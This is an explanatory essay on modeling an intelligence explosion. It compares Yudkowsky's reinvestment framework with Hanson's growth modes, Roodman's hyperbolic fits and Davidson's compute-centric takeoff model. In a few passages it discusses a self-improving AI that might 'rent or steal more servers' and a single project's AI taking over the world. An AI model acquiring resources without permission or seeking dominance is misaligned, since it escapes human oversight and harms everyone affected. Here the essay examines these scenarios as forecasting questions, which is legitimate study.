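# Modeling an intelligence explosion: returns on cognitive reinvestment or economic growth models?

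## What is an intelligence explosion, and what are returns on cognitive reinvestment?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones still, so that progress keeps speeding up. Researchers disagree about whether this could happen, how long takeoff (the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it) would last, and what sort of model could settle either question. In 2013, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for starting with a mind and modeling how much better it gets at thinking when it uses its thinking to improve itself. Others start from the equations economists use to model the growth of whole economies.

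The statistician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine would design better machines than people can, and Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

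This argument has a gap. Even if each machine can design a better one, the improvements might shrink from one machine to the next or take longer and longer to find, in which case there would be no intelligence explosion.

### The growth equation

A short equation separates the possibilities. Let A be the ability of an AI system, and suppose that the speed at which A improves depends on A itself:

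dA/dt = kA^p

The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent p measures how strongly present ability feeds back into further improvement. When p equals 1, a system that is twice as able adds ability twice as fast, so growth is exponential, with a fixed doubling time. When p is below 1, ability still rises without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. When p is above 1, growth is hyperbolic. Each doubling takes less time than the last, and the doubling times shrink so quickly that their sum is finite. The solution therefore reaches infinity at a finite time, t = 1/[(p − 1)kA₀^(p−1)], where A₀ is the starting ability.

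Some numbers help. Start with A = 1 and set k so that ability begins by growing at 10% a year:

| p | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 16.6 years | Doublings keep slowing |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | Doublings keep the same pace |
| 2 | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years | Infinity at year 10 |

No real quantity reaches infinity, so a hyperbolic curve can only describe growth until some physical limit stops it. The philosopher David Chalmers pointed out in *The Singularity* (2010) that a measure of intelligence that explodes will almost certainly have a rescaled version, perhaps its logarithm, that does not, so a claim about p means little without a specified way to measure A.

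An economic growth model is a set of equations that links an economy's output to its workers, capital and technology, and the growth of those inputs back to output. Economists check such models against records such as output and population. In these models, an individual mind's thinking usually appears only as part of the total labor supply.

### What a mind can invest in

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, addressed the gap in Good's argument. Almost no formal work on the question existed. Anders Sandberg had surveyed models of technological speedup in 2010 and found a "notable lack" of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur. Economists and futurists had modeled economies full of human-level machines, but not machines that were smarter than any human and could build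 even smarter ones.

Yudkowsky wanted to determine the return on cognitive reinvestment, or how much more a mind improves its thinking by using its present ability to improve itself. Thinking produces faster computers, more computers or better algorithms, and these produce more thinking. In a summary posted online, Yudkowsky asked whether this process would "die out or blow up".

He called the subject microeconomics because a capable AI would behave like an investor. It would buy whatever improvement was cheapest, and if one route closed, it would look for another. With a given amount of computing power it could run more minds, faster minds, larger minds or better-designed minds. Yudkowsky ranks the returns on these as follows:

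quantity < (size, speed) < quality

Faster brains help more than extra brains because some work has to happen in order. Even with more engineers, nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine. One fast processor can also do the work of several slow ones by taking turns, but the reverse isn't always true. Larger brains help more than extra brains for a related reason. A processor split into ten parts with low-bandwidth connections between them never outperforms the original and often does much worse. So Yudkowsky doubts that ten times as many researchers with brains a fifth of the size would be a net gain, though he admits to "considerable handwaving" here.

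One of Yudkowsky's illustrations is a 1999 chess game that Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a World Team. More than fifty thousand people took part at least once, and they chose the team's moves by majority vote. The team played far better than its members could have alone, but Kasparov still won. Yudkowsky acknowledged in an update that Kasparov was reading the team's discussion forum during the game, which weakens the example.

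Quality ranks highest because no number of chimpanzees can match the intellectual output of one human. This part of the ranking seems to me the hardest to deny and the hardest to quantify.

### The reactor: why the multiplier does not fix the speed

Yudkowsky starts with a nuclear reactor to show how feedback works. He uses it as a simple process to practice on and does not claim that minds resemble uranium.

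In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago set off the first human-made self-sustaining fission reaction, in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks. Whether such a reaction grows depends on the neutron multiplication factor, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. Physicists write this factor as k, but it is unrelated to the k in the growth equation. The reaction dies away if the factor is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. Fermi's pile had k = 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down after 28 minutes.

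The neutron level took two minutes to double because about 0.6% of the neutrons come late, from the breakdown of short-lived fission products. The rest, called "prompt" neutrons, come from the fission itself. For prompt neutrons alone, k was 0.9946, too low to keep the reaction going, so the pile's activity could grow only as fast as the late neutrons arrived. If prompt neutrons alone had given k = 1.0006, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the fourteen doublings that Fermi's team watched over 28 minutes would have taken 1.4 seconds.

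Both cases have the same multiplier and take the same number of rounds to double (about 1,156). They differ only in generation time, which is how long one trip around the feedback loop takes. Likewise, we could know that each AI improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size and still not know whether takeoff would last hours or a century.

### Fizzle, combustion and explosion

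Yudkowsky then lets k stand for the return on cognitive reinvestment and sketches three cases.

In the intelligence fizzle, k is below 1. The argument for this scenario is that many problems in computer science require exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance. An AI that invests an amount of work w in improving itself would get back only log(w). If it reinvests that, it gets log(w + log(w)), and the sequence levels off almost immediately. With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first three values are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915. In this world, engineers might build an artificial John von Neumann, the mathematician many people regard as the cleverest person of his century, but millions of copies would accomplish only slightly more than one, and the engineers might decide that running it isn't worth the electricity.

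In the intelligence combustion scenario, k is slightly above 1, and growth speeds up gradually enough for people to react. The argument is that world output has grown roughly exponentially for many decades in an economy full of clever agents who reinvest what they discover, and there is no obvious reason AI would change that. On this view, any single AI would also be small next to an economy of seven billion people, so most improvements to the AI would come from outside it. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who forecasts from past growth modes, the long periods in which world output doubled at a steady rate.

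The intelligence explosion proper needs a k well above 1 and a short reinvestment loop. The central argument for it is that humans have never reinvested in their own brains. Agriculture, science and computers all brought enormous gains, but nobody could use them to get faster neurons or a larger cortex. An AI could use its gains to improve its own thinking. It might rewrite its code, or rent or steal more servers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. Yudkowsky supposes that by the time these quick gains ran out, the AI would be smart enough to design molecular machinery and get laboratories to make the first parts.

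These cases do not match the three ranges of p exactly. A fizzle levels off, but growth under the equation with p below 1 never does. A constant k above 1, however large, gives exponential growth if the generation time is also constant. Hyperbolic growth requires k to rise, or the generation time to fall, as the AI improves.

### Researchers who run on their own chips

In the usual form of Moore's Law, computing speed doubles every 18 months. Human engineers achieved that while thinking at a constant speed. If the engineers were programs running on the latest chips, each doubling would make them think faster, so the next round would be shorter.

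The first doubling of the researchers' thinking speed takes 18 months. They then think twice as fast, so they finish the next 18 months' worth of work in 9 calendar months. The next two doublings take 4.5 months and 2.25 months. The total time approaches 36 months without ever passing it, so on paper, speed becomes infinite within three years.

Yudkowsky also gives a continuous version. If y is the time the researchers have experienced and their speed is e^y, then dy/dt = e^y, and y reaches infinity in finite time. Their speed follows the growth equation with p = 2. With the same 18-month doubling, the limit comes sooner, at about 26 months, because the researchers speed up continuously instead of waiting for each full doubling.

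Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, since each could happen without the other. Yudkowsky does not believe the 36-month figure either. He expects better algorithms to matter more than faster chips, and chip factories are slow to build. He still thinks chip progress should outpace the old trend if researchers could use their results to make themselves faster. His reasoning applies the Lucas critique, which holds that an observed trend may break when its underlying causes change.

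One objection is that chips might get harder to improve at just the rate that the researchers get better, as the inventor Ray Kurzweil once suggested to Yudkowsky. This is possible, but Yudkowsky sees no reason why the difficulty should jump just when AIs take over the research. A second objection, which seems to me more serious, is that fast thinkers may have to wait for slow experiments, as astronomers already wait for telescope time. Yudkowsky grants that instruments and machinery could slow the whole loop, as delayed neutrons slow a nuclear chain reaction. He answers that most laboratories shut overnight so that their researchers can sleep, which suggests that thinking is the scarcer resource in most fields. A fast AI would also work on better instruments.

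### The evidence from hominids and chess

Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns comes from human evolution. If each gain in intelligence had required ten times as much natural selection as the one before, the later gains should have taken far longer. But by his figures, it took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and only 1.8 million more to get to *Homo sapiens*.

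Named fossils are arbitrary markers, and nobody knows how much cognitive improvement falls in each interval, so Yudkowsky adds an argument from brain size. The human brain uses roughly 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let a smaller brain do the same work, and extra thinking were worth little, the brain should shrink to save energy. Hominid brains instead grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Better brain design must therefore have made additional brain tissue more valuable, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light. Yudkowsky admits that this argument shows the direction of the effect but provides almost no numbers.

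Yudkowsky uses a result from population genetics to argue against the possibility that much stronger selection for intelligence hid diminishing returns. A mutation that raises fitness by a small fraction s has only about a 2s chance of spreading through the whole population. Even a mutation with a 3% advantage has only a 6% chance of spreading, and takes about 768 generations to do so in a population of 100,000. If the benefit of each mutation had kept shrinking, evolution would have more or less stalled.

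A harder objection is that humans surpassed chimpanzees through a single lucky step, language, which let knowledge accumulate across generations, and that an AI cannot cross that threshold a second time. Yudkowsky accepts that such thresholds exist but finds it implausible that so young a species has already crossed all of them. People still cannot copy skills from one brain to another or edit their own neural code.

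The argument for an explosion is that natural selection did not get better at improving hominid brains as those brains improved, whereas an AI could use its growing intelligence to improve itself faster and faster. This assumes that improvements above the human level are about as hard to make as those below it, which the fossil record cannot show. Yudkowsky's best support for the assumption is that human brains look badly designed for much of what they do (most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads) and that he knows of no reason for the difficulty to rise sharply just past the human level.

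Computer chess provides evidence of both low and high returns. A fixed program's playing strength rises only linearly as its computing power grows exponentially, a small-scale example of the diminishing returns that could make an intelligence explosion fizzle. But better software has brought large gains. By Yudkowsky's figures, Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, had a rating of around 2,700 on 11.8 billion operations a second. Deep Rybka 3 later reached 3,202 on 2.4 billion, about 500 points more with a fifth of the computation, although the two ratings come from different pools of opponents. Human programmers made those gains, so they are evidence that better design improves performance, but not that a program can find the better design itself.

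Other records are also mixed. Intel spent exponentially more on research and got exponentially faster chips. Science as a whole publishes exponentially more papers, but Yudkowsky suspects that the rate of real progress has stayed about constant. He concludes that no single law describes returns, which depend on many variables, and that each record shows only part of the relationship.

### A program for settling the dispute

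Because informal arguments could go on forever, Yudkowsky proposed three steps to formalize them. The first is to write each person's position separately as a set of curves relating investment to output. Each person would have to say which curves history has ruled out and why, and any suspicious kinks would be visible. The second is to put the rival positions into a common format, with a large table showing which assumptions lead to which outcomes and which observations count against them. The last and most ambitious step is to build a single model broad enough to include something like the truth. It would give more weight to simpler curves, update on the historical record, and produce probabilities.

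Yudkowsky insists that this is not curve-fitting. Nobody knows the true curve of hominid evolution, so a modeler should keep every regular curve that is consistent with the evidence and report how much those curves disagree. Even then, he expected only a few yes-or-no answers, one of which would probably be that an intelligence explosion would be fast.

He did not carry out the program. He fitted no curves to data in the report, and he conceded that his model made only "vague qualitative predictions". He wrote that the climb to superintelligence might take months or years, or days or seconds. I take the ranking of investments and the reactor lesson seriously, but a forecast that ranges from seconds to years is of little use for planning.

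### Chalmers and Bostrom

Good's argument depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations. If the gains instead run 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, intelligence levels off about 21% above where it began. In support of the thesis, Chalmers observes that a fairly small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was enough to produce a computer rather than nothing of importance. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is one data point from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent and could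 not have designed a computer, and that good ideas usually get harder to find. The best reply is in *Rebooting the Singularity*, by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought and a co-author. They defend a weaker version of the hypothesis, which they consider nearly as worrying, and support the stronger one with measured progress in machine learning and a model of when growth accelerates. This is the right kind of reply because, even if ideas get harder to find, the supply of AI researchers can grow faster than the difficulty does.

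In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the rate of improvement as optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence. If the AI supplies the effort in proportion to its own ability, growth is exponential when recalcitrance is constant, and it can be hyperbolic only if recalcitrance falls as the AI improves. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold by 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18. Thorstad accepts several of Bostrom's reasons for expecting quick early gains. For example, engineers who had just emulated a human brain in software could probably simplify it and make it run faster. But Thorstad finds nothing to show that such gains would continue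 long enough to produce superintelligence, and Bostrom acknowledges that improvements to brain emulations may soon bring diminishing returns.

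## Can the history of economic growth predict an intelligence explosion?

Yudkowsky had no measured curve of intelligence. The economist Robin Hanson had estimates of world output going back two million years, and he used them to forecast how fast the economy might grow after its next great change. He didn't need a theory of intelligence for this, but he had to assume that the next change would resemble the earlier ones.

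### Hunting, farming and industry

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) uses 54 estimates of world output, most of them from the economic historian Brad De Long. Nobody recorded output for most of human history, so De Long inferred it from population. People lived close to subsistence until the last few centuries, so output grew about as fast as population.

Hanson treats history as a sequence of growth modes. Each new mode starts out tiny inside the old economy, grows at its own steady rate and eventually outweighs it. He joins the output of an old mode, x, to the output of a new one, y, with a formula that economists often use to combine inputs:

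C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, C is the sum of the two outputs. When a is large, C stays close to whichever output is larger, so growth switches abruptly to the faster rate. When a is near 0, each mode makes the other more productive and the switch takes a long time. Hanson estimated a and the doubling times from the data.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest mode | Speedup over the mode before |
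|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC | about 150 times (compared with the growth of animal brains) |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about AD 2020 | about 140 times |

The 6.3 years is shorter than the roughly 15 years world output now takes to double because growth has not yet reached the industrial mode's full speed. Hanson's estimate of the parameter a for the change from farming to industry is only 0.094, which makes the switch very slow. He also tried a sum of four exponential curves, which gives industry a doubling time of 15 years but needs an extra mode with a 58-year doubling time that he found hard to interpret. Both fits miss the estimates by less than 2% on average. The best single hyperbola misses by 10% and reaches infinity in 2004.

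If the next growth mode is a hundred times faster than today's economy, a 15-year doubling time shrinks to about 55 days. Hanson's own estimates vary. In June 1998, he told a mailing list that the next doubling time might be between one month and four years. His preferred fit in the May 2000 revision of the paper gives 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In the abstract of a later version, he wrote that the record "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days. *Economics Of The Singularity*, his 2008 article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, gives a range of a week to a month, based on past speedups of 60 to 250 times.

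That last range roughly follows from the 6.3-year doubling time, which gives 9 to 38 days, but not from a 15-year doubling time, which would give 22 to 91 days. So even if the pattern continues, the forecast depends heavily on the doubling time one assumes for the industrial mode.

Hanson is less sure about the date. The hunting economy doubled about nine times and the farming economy about seven. The industrial economy had already doubled ten times by 2008, so on that pattern the next mode is overdue. Animal brains doubled 16 times before humans appeared, and if the industrial economy also doubles 16 times, the next mode would arrive around 2075.

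He tested both fits on data up to 1900. The four-curve version forecast that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred version forecast only 22-fold growth because it put the switch to industry around 2060, though its doubling time for industry was nearly the same as the one from the full data. The test was fair but easy, since industry was well under way in 1900. Forecasting the next mode is harder because that mode has not begun, and the forecast rests on two earlier transitions, or three if animal brains count.

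### An economy of copied minds

Extrapolating from past growth can suggest how fast the economy might grow, but not what would cause the speedup. In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson reasoned that no improvement to one small sector could speed up the whole economy so much. But wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries, so anything that replaced human labor would affect every sector. His favored candidate was whole brain emulation, in which engineers scan a human brain in fine detail and simulate it on a computer. The first emulation might cost billions of dollars, and the millionth copy perhaps thousands.

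Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, had already worked out what cheap machine workers would do to growth. He starts from a standard equation for output:

Y = A L^α K^β M^γ

Here A is the general level of technology, L is labor, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. Hanson sets L = H + U, where H is the number of human workers and U is the number of machines that can do a human's job. As long as these machines cost more than people earn, nobody builds them, so U is zero. Once they are cheap enough, investors build as many as the economy can use.

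In his example, general technology improves by 1% a year, population grows by 1.5% a year, and computer prices halve every two years, which is a continuous decline of about 35% a year. The exponents are 0.25 for labor, 0.5 for other capital and 0.02 for computers. Before machine workers arrive, the growth rate is

(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 35%) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) ≈ 4.3%

Afterwards, labor is one more thing that computers supply, so its 0.25 joins the computers' 0.02:

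(1% + 0.27 × 35%) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) ≈ 45%

The doubling time of output falls from 16 years to 18 months. Human wages may fall as fast as computer prices, although people who own a share of the machines can still get rich. If some jobs stay exclusively human because customers want a real person to serve them, growth is a little slower. With a human share of 0.05, output doubles every 27 months.

Eighteen months is much longer than a few weeks, but Hanson chose his assumptions to be conservative. In another version of the model, where technology improves as firms gain experience, cutting the human share from 0.25 to 0.241 reduces the doubling time to 13 months. At 0.24 the model has no steady growth rate, and growth keeps accelerating.

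Hanson claimed in 2008 that copies of ordinary minds would be enough to speed up the economy enormously, even without machines cleverer than people. The model leaves out the effect of greater intelligence, which is not necessarily negligible. It therefore does not answer Yudkowsky's question about returns on cognitive reinvestment, and high returns would make growth faster still.

### The 2008 debate

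Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about these methods on a shared blog in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. Both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that its effects would be almost unprecedented. They disagreed most about whether a single AI, written by programmers, might go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

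Hanson wanted abstractions to work on familiar cases before anyone applied them to unfamiliar ones. An abstraction here is a way of grouping different things to make predictions about them, as economists do with "capital" or "innovation". He thought the abstractions of growth economics had passed this test, since thousands of researchers had used them for decades on many different systems. They also seemed to fit a self-improving AI, which is a largely autonomous system whose capacity depends on what it knows and whose growth speeds up when feedback gets stronger. Yudkowsky had worked out his own abstractions, which few other analysts had adopted and which had no such track record. Hanson concluded that it was up to Yudkowsky to show why they made a sudden takeover likely.

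Yudkowsky replied that a good record is a reason to trust a forecast only while the underlying causes stay the same. Engineers could calculate the path of the first moon rocket because they knew how each part behaved. For a project that resembles many earlier ones, he recommends the outside view, forecasting from the record of similar cases and ignoring reasons this one might go better. But an AI that redesigns itself would be new, so he thinks the best anyone can do is reason about causes and accept loose conclusions.

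Yudkowsky's objection is the Lucas critique, which he also used against extending Moore's Law: a past trend may not continue when its causes change. Human brains of fixed speed and design did all the inventing behind Hanson's growth record, and a self-improving AI would take over that work. Yudkowsky pointed out that house prices had fallen after a long rise even without a deep change in causes.

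Yudkowsky also objected to Hanson's list of past "singularities", which grouped self-improving AI with human brains, farming and industry. He replied that to group them this way "is very nearly to finish your thesis right there". He would compare self-improving AI only with the origin of life. For nine billion years, stars formed and burned without passing on whatever had made some of them last longer. Then a molecule began to copy itself with errors, some of the errors made better copiers, and improvements could accumulate. Nobody could have predicted that by extending an earlier trend. A different comparison gives a different forecast, and the outside view has no rule for choosing which comparison to use.

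He illustrates the alternative with an example about hemlock. We can predict from earlier deaths that hemlock will kill Socrates, but someone who understood how the poison acts on nerves and muscles could predict this without knowing about any earlier deaths.

Hanson answered that everything is new at some point, and that people always have to understand new things with abstractions learned from old ones. His own abstractions came from growth theory and were more than a list of past events. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the historical pattern broke, Hanson gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that it would not continue roughly as before.

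The Lucas critique weakens the growth-mode forecast most, because that forecast doesn't model the causes of growth. It weakens the copied-minds model less, because that model works out the effects of a specific cause. But even the copied-minds model assumes that computer prices will keep halving every two years, a trend that human engineers produced. Hanson himself expected computers to improve faster once the economy sped up.

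Yudkowsky's method gives imprecise predictions, which may be the only honest kind if the causes of growth really do change. He was willing to say that "things should speed up here", but not that a doubling time should be cut in half. He admitted that it had never occurred to him that his view should produce numbers until Hanson suggested checking it against past growth rates.

### Could one project outrun the world?

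Even if growth speeds up as much as Hanson expects, it might be concentrated in one project or spread across millions of firms. Hanson introduced this question with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to build tools that improve its own tools, keep the improvements to itself, and emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

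The closest real case Hanson knew was that of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team does not seem to have become radically more productive, even at improving its tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation is that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

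Yudkowsky called the comparison between Engelbart's mouse and a self-improving AI "flabbergasting". He thinks the important variable is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. Engelbart's tools helped people work, but they didn't change the brains of the people designing the tools.

Hanson put more weight on how easily knowledge spreads to others. Humans gained a vast lead over chimpanzees, who could not copy what humans learned, while farmers and industrialists had far smaller leads because their neighbors could copy them. He expected the leading firm in brain emulation to make trillions of dollars and the leading country perhaps to become as dominant as Britain once was, but he did not expect either to take over the world.

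Carl Shulman, a guest contributor to the debate, thought copying would change this. He argued that a project could scan a few loyal experts and run millions of copies that began with identical aims. They could buy hardware in several countries, and organizations often keep technical secrets for at least a few months. Hanson doubted that the copies would stay united, since even twins fight, and he expected firms to choose whom to scan based on earning power.

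Hanson's growth forecast strengthens Shulman's point about secrecy. In an economy that doubles every 15 years, a competitor with a six-month lead is about 2% larger than its rivals, but if output doubles every 55 days, the same lead makes it ten times as large. Ideas would have to leak much faster than they do now for rivals to keep up, and it is hard to know whether they would.

A model of total output cannot distinguish one project outgrowing the rest of the economy from many projects growing together. If a project starts with a ten-thousandth of world output and doubles every month, after ten months it will have grown about a thousandfold, to roughly a tenth of the size of the rest of the economy. A thousand rivals that each started a thousand times smaller and doubled just as fast would add the same amount to world output, but no single organization would be about to outgrow everyone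 else combined. To tell the cases apart, a modeler needs to know how much firms depend on their suppliers, how much they learn from one another, and whether success comes from a few crucial choices or many small ones. Hanson listed these factors during the debate, but his growth equations do not include them.

### One smooth curve or several steps?

Other researchers see a single acceleration in the same history. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a hyperbolic curve with random shocks to world output since 10,000 BC. He estimates that the growth rate rises with output to the power 0.55, which corresponds to p = 1.55 in the growth equation. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* gives a similar range, 1.5 to 1.75. Roodman's median date for infinite output is 2047. He reads this as a sign that the world economy is less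 stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, not as a literal forecast. His caution is sensible, since Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to population in 1960 and found that it reached infinity on November 13, 2026.

Ben Garfinkel objected that the early data are too weak to choose between such a curve and a one-time jump around the Industrial Revolution. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he reports that one widely used set of population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC seems to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose figures Hanson's series also uses, wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often" (quoted in Roodman's plain-language account for Open Philanthropy). For the time before 10,000 BC, Hanson has only two population estimates.

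In a comment on Garfinkel's post, Roodman accepted that growth may have sped up in steps. Output in 1820 was surprisingly high relative to his own curve, fitted to data up to 1700. But he added that Hanson's steps also lead to a singularity if extrapolated, since a growth mode in which the economy doubles in days could give way within days to one in which it doubles in seconds. For the question of an intelligence explosion, whether growth speeds up smoothly or in steps therefore matters less than whether to extrapolate at all.

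Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued for smooth acceleration in the same discussion. He objected that three separate exponentials need more adjustable parameters and still fit the data after 1500 badly. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he had defined slow takeoff as the world economy completing a doubling within four years before it first completes one within a single year. That means growth averaging roughly 19% a year for four years before any year of 100% growth. Hanson's 2008 scenario, in which output starts to double annually within three years of the first visible change, is close to the boundary between slow and fast takeoff.

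Christiano expects slow takeoff because many people are trying to profit from AI. He expects that before anyone builds an extremely powerful system, someone will have built a slightly weaker one that is already transforming the economy. Yudkowsky disagreed when they discussed this in 2021. He thought regulation and slow adoption could keep early AI from raising economic output much, and that a modest change in design might then produce a sudden leap in ability, as he believes happened between chimpanzees and humans.

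The research group AI Impacts looked for sudden leaps in 37 technological trends and measured each leap by how many years of progress it represented at the earlier rate. By 2020 it had found ten that clearly represented more than a century of progress. Because the group sought out likely leaps, its count shows that large ones happen but not how often to expect them. One was the first nuclear weapons, which released vastly more energy per kilogram than any earlier explosive. Yet Hanson found no short-term acceleration in world output from 1950 to 2003 that he could attribute to any particular technology. A sudden leap in AI ability could likewise come well before any change in world output.

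## What do economic models with AI built in predict?

Hanson and Roodman fitted curves to total output, which leaves open who did the inventing. Later models put AI inside the economy, as a worker and as a researcher, and calculate what follows. Most of them share an equation for how research produces new technology:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research effort (such as the number of researchers), and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, while if λ is 0.5, it multiplies the speed by only 1.4. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, a fixed group of researchers can keep technology growing at a constant percentage rate forever. If β is 1, each doubling of technology halves the growth rate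 the same group can achieve.

Steady growth therefore requires a growing number of researchers. If their number grows at rate n, technology grows at λn/β in the long run. With λ = 1, β = 3.1 and 4% more researchers each year, technology improves by about 1.3% a year. Economists call this a semi-endogenous growth model because research drives growth inside the model, but the long-run rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given.

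AI could remove that dependence. Suppose programs do all the research, and better technology lets us run proportionally more of them. Then L is proportional to A, and the equation becomes dA/dt = δA^(1+λ−β), up to a constant. This is the growth equation for an intelligence explosion, with p = 1 + λ − β, so progress is hyperbolic if λ is greater than β. If β is 3.1, λ would be far too small for that.

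The equation also assumes that every doubling of researchers speeds progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, from the research group Epoch AI, calls this implausible for the enormous numbers of AI researchers that automation would bring. At some point there may be no more useful ways to divide up the work. The article still predicts that automated research will probably produce a technological explosion.

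### What happens to the tasks AI can't do?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones treat AI as the latest stage of an automation process that has run since the spinning jenny. They begin with a model by the economist Joseph Zeira, in which people do some tasks and machines do the rest. If machines do a share α of the tasks and technology improves at rate g, output per worker grows at g/(1 − α). With g at 1%, raising α from one third to two thirds doubles growth from 1.5% to 3%, because extra output pays for extra machines.

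Two centuries of automation should then have steadily raised the growth rate, but over most of the twentieth century it didn't rise. Their explanation uses an observation by the economist William Baumol. Farming became far more productive, and for that reason it shrank as a share of the economy, as spending moved to whatever was still slow and expensive to produce. Growth therefore comes to depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

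Research has the same weakness. If a project needs a month of design and a month of laboratory work, an AI that designs instantly cuts it to one month, and a better AI cuts it no further. Aghion and his co-authors conclude that such bottlenecks can prevent explosive growth even when AI automates much of the production of ideas. They also describe a case in which AI slows or ends growth. If some steps in research still need people, but AI makes it easier for rivals to take an inventor's customers, fewer people will find inventing worthwhile.

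The growth these models predict depends on how much work is left for humans and how much the rest of the work relies on it. Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, concluded that AI able to replace human workers could plausibly push world growth above 30% a year this century. Trammell and Korinek's literature review found that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically in nearly every model, but that automating research alone might not.

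### Davidson's 2023 model

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) used these ideas to forecast how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate 100%. "Readily" means that firms would profit from using the AI and could reorganize around it within a year.

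He measures the distance in effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. For the largest training run, it is the product of three things:

effective compute = software efficiency × computations per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do every cognitive task needs 10,000 times the effective compute of AI able to do a fifth of them. He acknowledges that the evidence is thin. OpenAI used about 300 times as much computation to train GPT-3 as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more jumps of that size might close the gap, which would be a factor of nearly 100,000. Comparing brain sizes suggests a smaller gap. If a 10% larger brain adds 5 IQ points, a brain ten times the size adds about 120, and a model ten times larger might need 100 times the training compute. He allows for a factor as low as 10 or as high as 100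 million.

The speed of the change depends partly on the returns to research and the growth of investment. In the historical data, each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research came with about five doublings of computation per dollar. For software, the figure was about 1.25, but the data were much less reliable. Davidson expected investment to jump once AI could automate about 6% of tasks and investors recognized its value. Each year after that, companies would roughly triple the share of the world's chips used in their largest training run, until that share could grow no further.

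AI then begins to automate tasks. If it automates half the tasks in a field, people can move to the other half and do twice as much of it, so output at least doubles. Output can rise further if AI work is plentiful, but the tasks people still do limit the gain. In Davidson's formula, automating a share x of tasks multiplies output by between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³. Automating half the tasks multiplies output by 2 to 8, and automating a fifth multiplies it by 1.25 to about 2. The same formula applies to research. Faster research raises effective compute, which lets AI do more tasks, and a richer economy can afford larger training runs.

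| Version of the calculation | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Human investment only, rough arithmetic | 8 |
| Human investment only, with more delays and bottlenecks | 12 |
| AI automation added | 5 |
| Median over many runs with randomly drawn inputs | 3 |

The last step shortens takeoff for two reasons. A very large gap is impossible if full automation is fairly easy, so the typical gap in the random runs is smaller than 10,000. In some runs, AI research is also easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so research is already accelerating when the measured takeoff period begins.

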